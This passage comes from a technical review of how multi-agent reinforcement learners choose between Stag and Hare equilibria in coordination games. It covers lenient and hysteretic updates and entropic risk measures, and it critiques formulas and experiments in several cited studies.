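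Forgiveness can also help agents stay at Stag. The earlier Q-learner, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 10% exploration, abandoned Stag after three failed hunts in a row. If it uses a rate of 0.01 when lowering its estimates, it abandons Stag after 29. Ganguly and colleagues argue that hysteretic and lenient methods are good at finding cooperation but lose it when a partner's behaviour stays noisy. They don't test these methods, and their claim is too broad in this example. With *h* = 1/10, Stag keeps the higher average estimate as long as the partner hunts it more than one time in six.

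But ignoring low rewards is a mistake when the partner keeps failing to cooperate. Suppose a partner plays Stag 40% of the time and never changes. An agent that learns from the best of three rewards keeps playing Stag and earns an average of 1.6 a round, although it could earn 2.4 by playing Hare.

Lenient learners can also mistake a bad action for a good one because of lucky rewards. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 1. The best of five such rewards averages about 4.1, so a lenient agent would prefer this action to one that always gives 2. Wei and Luke designed their algorithm to handle random rewards as well as relative overgeneralization.

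Permanent mistakes cause a similar problem. In Wang and colleagues' harshest game, an error rate of 10% is enough to make Hare the better equilibrium. Lenient agents can still settle on Stag because they discard most of the −10 payoffs from failed hunts. An agent could be lenient while its partner explores and stricter later, but the pair must pass the ordinary threshold before the leniency ends.

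### Valuing risk differently

An agent can also take every reward into account but prefer or avoid gambles. The entropic risk measure replaces an action's average payoff with

(1/*β*) ln(average of e^(*β* × payoff))

A positive *β* makes an agent risk-seeking, a negative one makes it risk-averse, and *β* = 0 gives the ordinary average. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* derives the threshold for any *β*. In the running example it is

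p* = (e^(2*β*) − 1) / (e^(4*β*) − e^(3*β*) + e^(2*β*) − 1)

| *β* | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

An agent with *β* = 0.28 values an even chance of 0 or 4 at about 2.53, compared with 2 for a risk-neutral agent. This preference lowers the threshold as much as a hysteretic learner does by halving its learning rate when rewards are lower than expected.

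Risk attitudes matter this much because Stag has the higher payoff but Hare has the better worst case, 2 instead of 0. When the action with the higher equilibrium payoff also has a worst case at least as good as the other action's, as in the Assurance game of Wang and colleagues, its threshold stays below 1/2 for every *β*. The study proves that a large population with rare errors then selects that action's equilibrium, whatever the population's attitude to risk.

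In the running example, the population's long-run switch from Hare to Stag comes at *β* ≈ 0.28 if all mistakes are equally likely, but at about 0.42 if mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, as in log-linear learning. For symmetric games with more than two actions and equally likely mistakes, the study proves that sufficiently risk-seeking populations select a strongly payoff-dominant equilibrium, if one exists. It also proves that sufficiently risk-averse populations select an equilibrium whose action has a strictly better worst case than the others, if one exists.

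Ganguly and colleagues reach the same conclusion about risk aversion with a different measure, which subtracts *β* times the standard deviation from the average reward. In a game where Hare always gives the same reward, this raises the threshold for Stag by roughly *β*√(p*(1 − p*)). Their printed formula also divides this increase by the spread of Stag's payoffs. That can't be right, because multiplying all the rewards by ten would then change the threshold, even though it scales the average and the standard deviation equally.

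Ganguly and colleagues propose applying caution to the updates instead of the rewards. Their agent tracks how often its partner has recently played Stag. When the partner is unpredictable, the agent makes smaller updates after rounds in which it played Stag and full updates after rounds in which it played Hare. They claim that this always lowers the threshold, but the effect depends on the agent's baseline, which is the average of its past rewards that it subtracts from each new reward.

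At the ordinary threshold, both actions have the same average payoff. If the baseline is higher than that payoff, both actions do worse than expected, but the smaller updates penalize Stag less, so the agent moves towards Stag. If the baseline is lower, both actions do better than expected, but the smaller updates reinforce Stag less, so the agent moves away from it. The method thus helps agents with a history of successful hunts to keep hunting, but makes it harder for agents with a history of failure to start. If the baseline equals the agent's current average reward, the threshold doesn't move.

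Their formula for the new threshold is correct to first order only if the baseline is exactly one point above the payoff for Hare. For two of the three games in their table, the formula gives 0.68 and 0.55, but the table lists 0.58 and 0.45. A different baseline can't explain the gap, because even a baseline equal to the highest reward in the game would give thresholds of about 0.63 and 0.50. The two printed values are therefore too low.

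In the experiments, an agent with smaller Stag updates hunted the stag more than 92% of the time against a noisy opponent, compared with about 75% for ordinary PPO and about 10% for an agent with larger Stag updates. But the opponent drew a new random strategy at every step and did not learn, so the experiment tested tolerance of noise rather than which basin two learners enter. The reported results also fit payoffs in the ratio 4 for a joint hunt, 1 for Hare and 0 for hunting alone. Those payoffs put the threshold at 1/4, so Stag is the better choice against an opponent that plays it half the time.

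Ganguly and colleagues label *β* = 1 inconsistently, which makes the results harder to interpret. They call it risk-seeking in this experiment, where it does best, and risk-averse in another, where cooperation falls to about half under heavy noise. It is therefore unclear whether the two experiments test the same method.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* examines what agents gain by being cautious. At each step, its algorithm estimates the payoffs and computes an equilibrium for agents that are risk-averse and choose with some randomness, rather than having each agent follow its own gradient. With enough risk aversion and randomness, only one equilibrium remains, much as with strong exploration.

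In the study's stag hunt, the most risk-averse agents settled on Hare. The study describes Hare as risk-dominant, but neither equilibrium is risk-dominant under its payoff table. Hunting the stag together pays 4 each, Hare always pays 2, and hunting the stag alone pays 0, so the deviation loss is 2 at both equilibria and the threshold is 1/2. Risk aversion still favours Hare because it has the better worst case. With the entropic measure, the threshold is 1/(1 + e^(2*β*)), which is above 1/2 for any negative *β*. The agents also play on a nine-by-nine grid, with hares next to their starting places and stags in the corners, so the journey may make hunting the stag riskier than it is in the table.

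The choice of equilibrium can explain only part of the difference in returns. A joint stag hunt pays twice as much as two hares, but the least cautious pairs earned about three times as much as the most cautious ones. The cautious agents must also have collected payoffs less often or mismatched more often, even though hares were closer.

The study also defines its risk parameter inconsistently. In the theory, larger values mean more risk aversion, while in the experiments they mean less. The experimental labels are probably right, because agents with large values chose Stag, as the risk-neutral agents did.

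The cautious agents kept a larger share of their returns with unreliable partners, but they started from a much lower level. A pair that earned 60 would have to lose more than two-thirds of it to do worse than a pair that always earned 20. The stag hunt results also come from a single random seed.

The case for risk aversion is stronger in the study's version of Overcooked, where moderately risk-averse agents earned about as much as the others with their usual partners. When a partner repeated one fixed action 30% of the time, these agents kept 60–80% of their returns, while risk-neutral agents and agents that computed ordinary Nash equilibria kept less than 40%. When the moderately risk-averse agents played with unfamiliar partners trained to compute Nash equilibria, they earned two to three times as much as those partners. Since both cooks receive the same reward for each delivery, the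 difference must come from the smaller rewards for preparing the soup.
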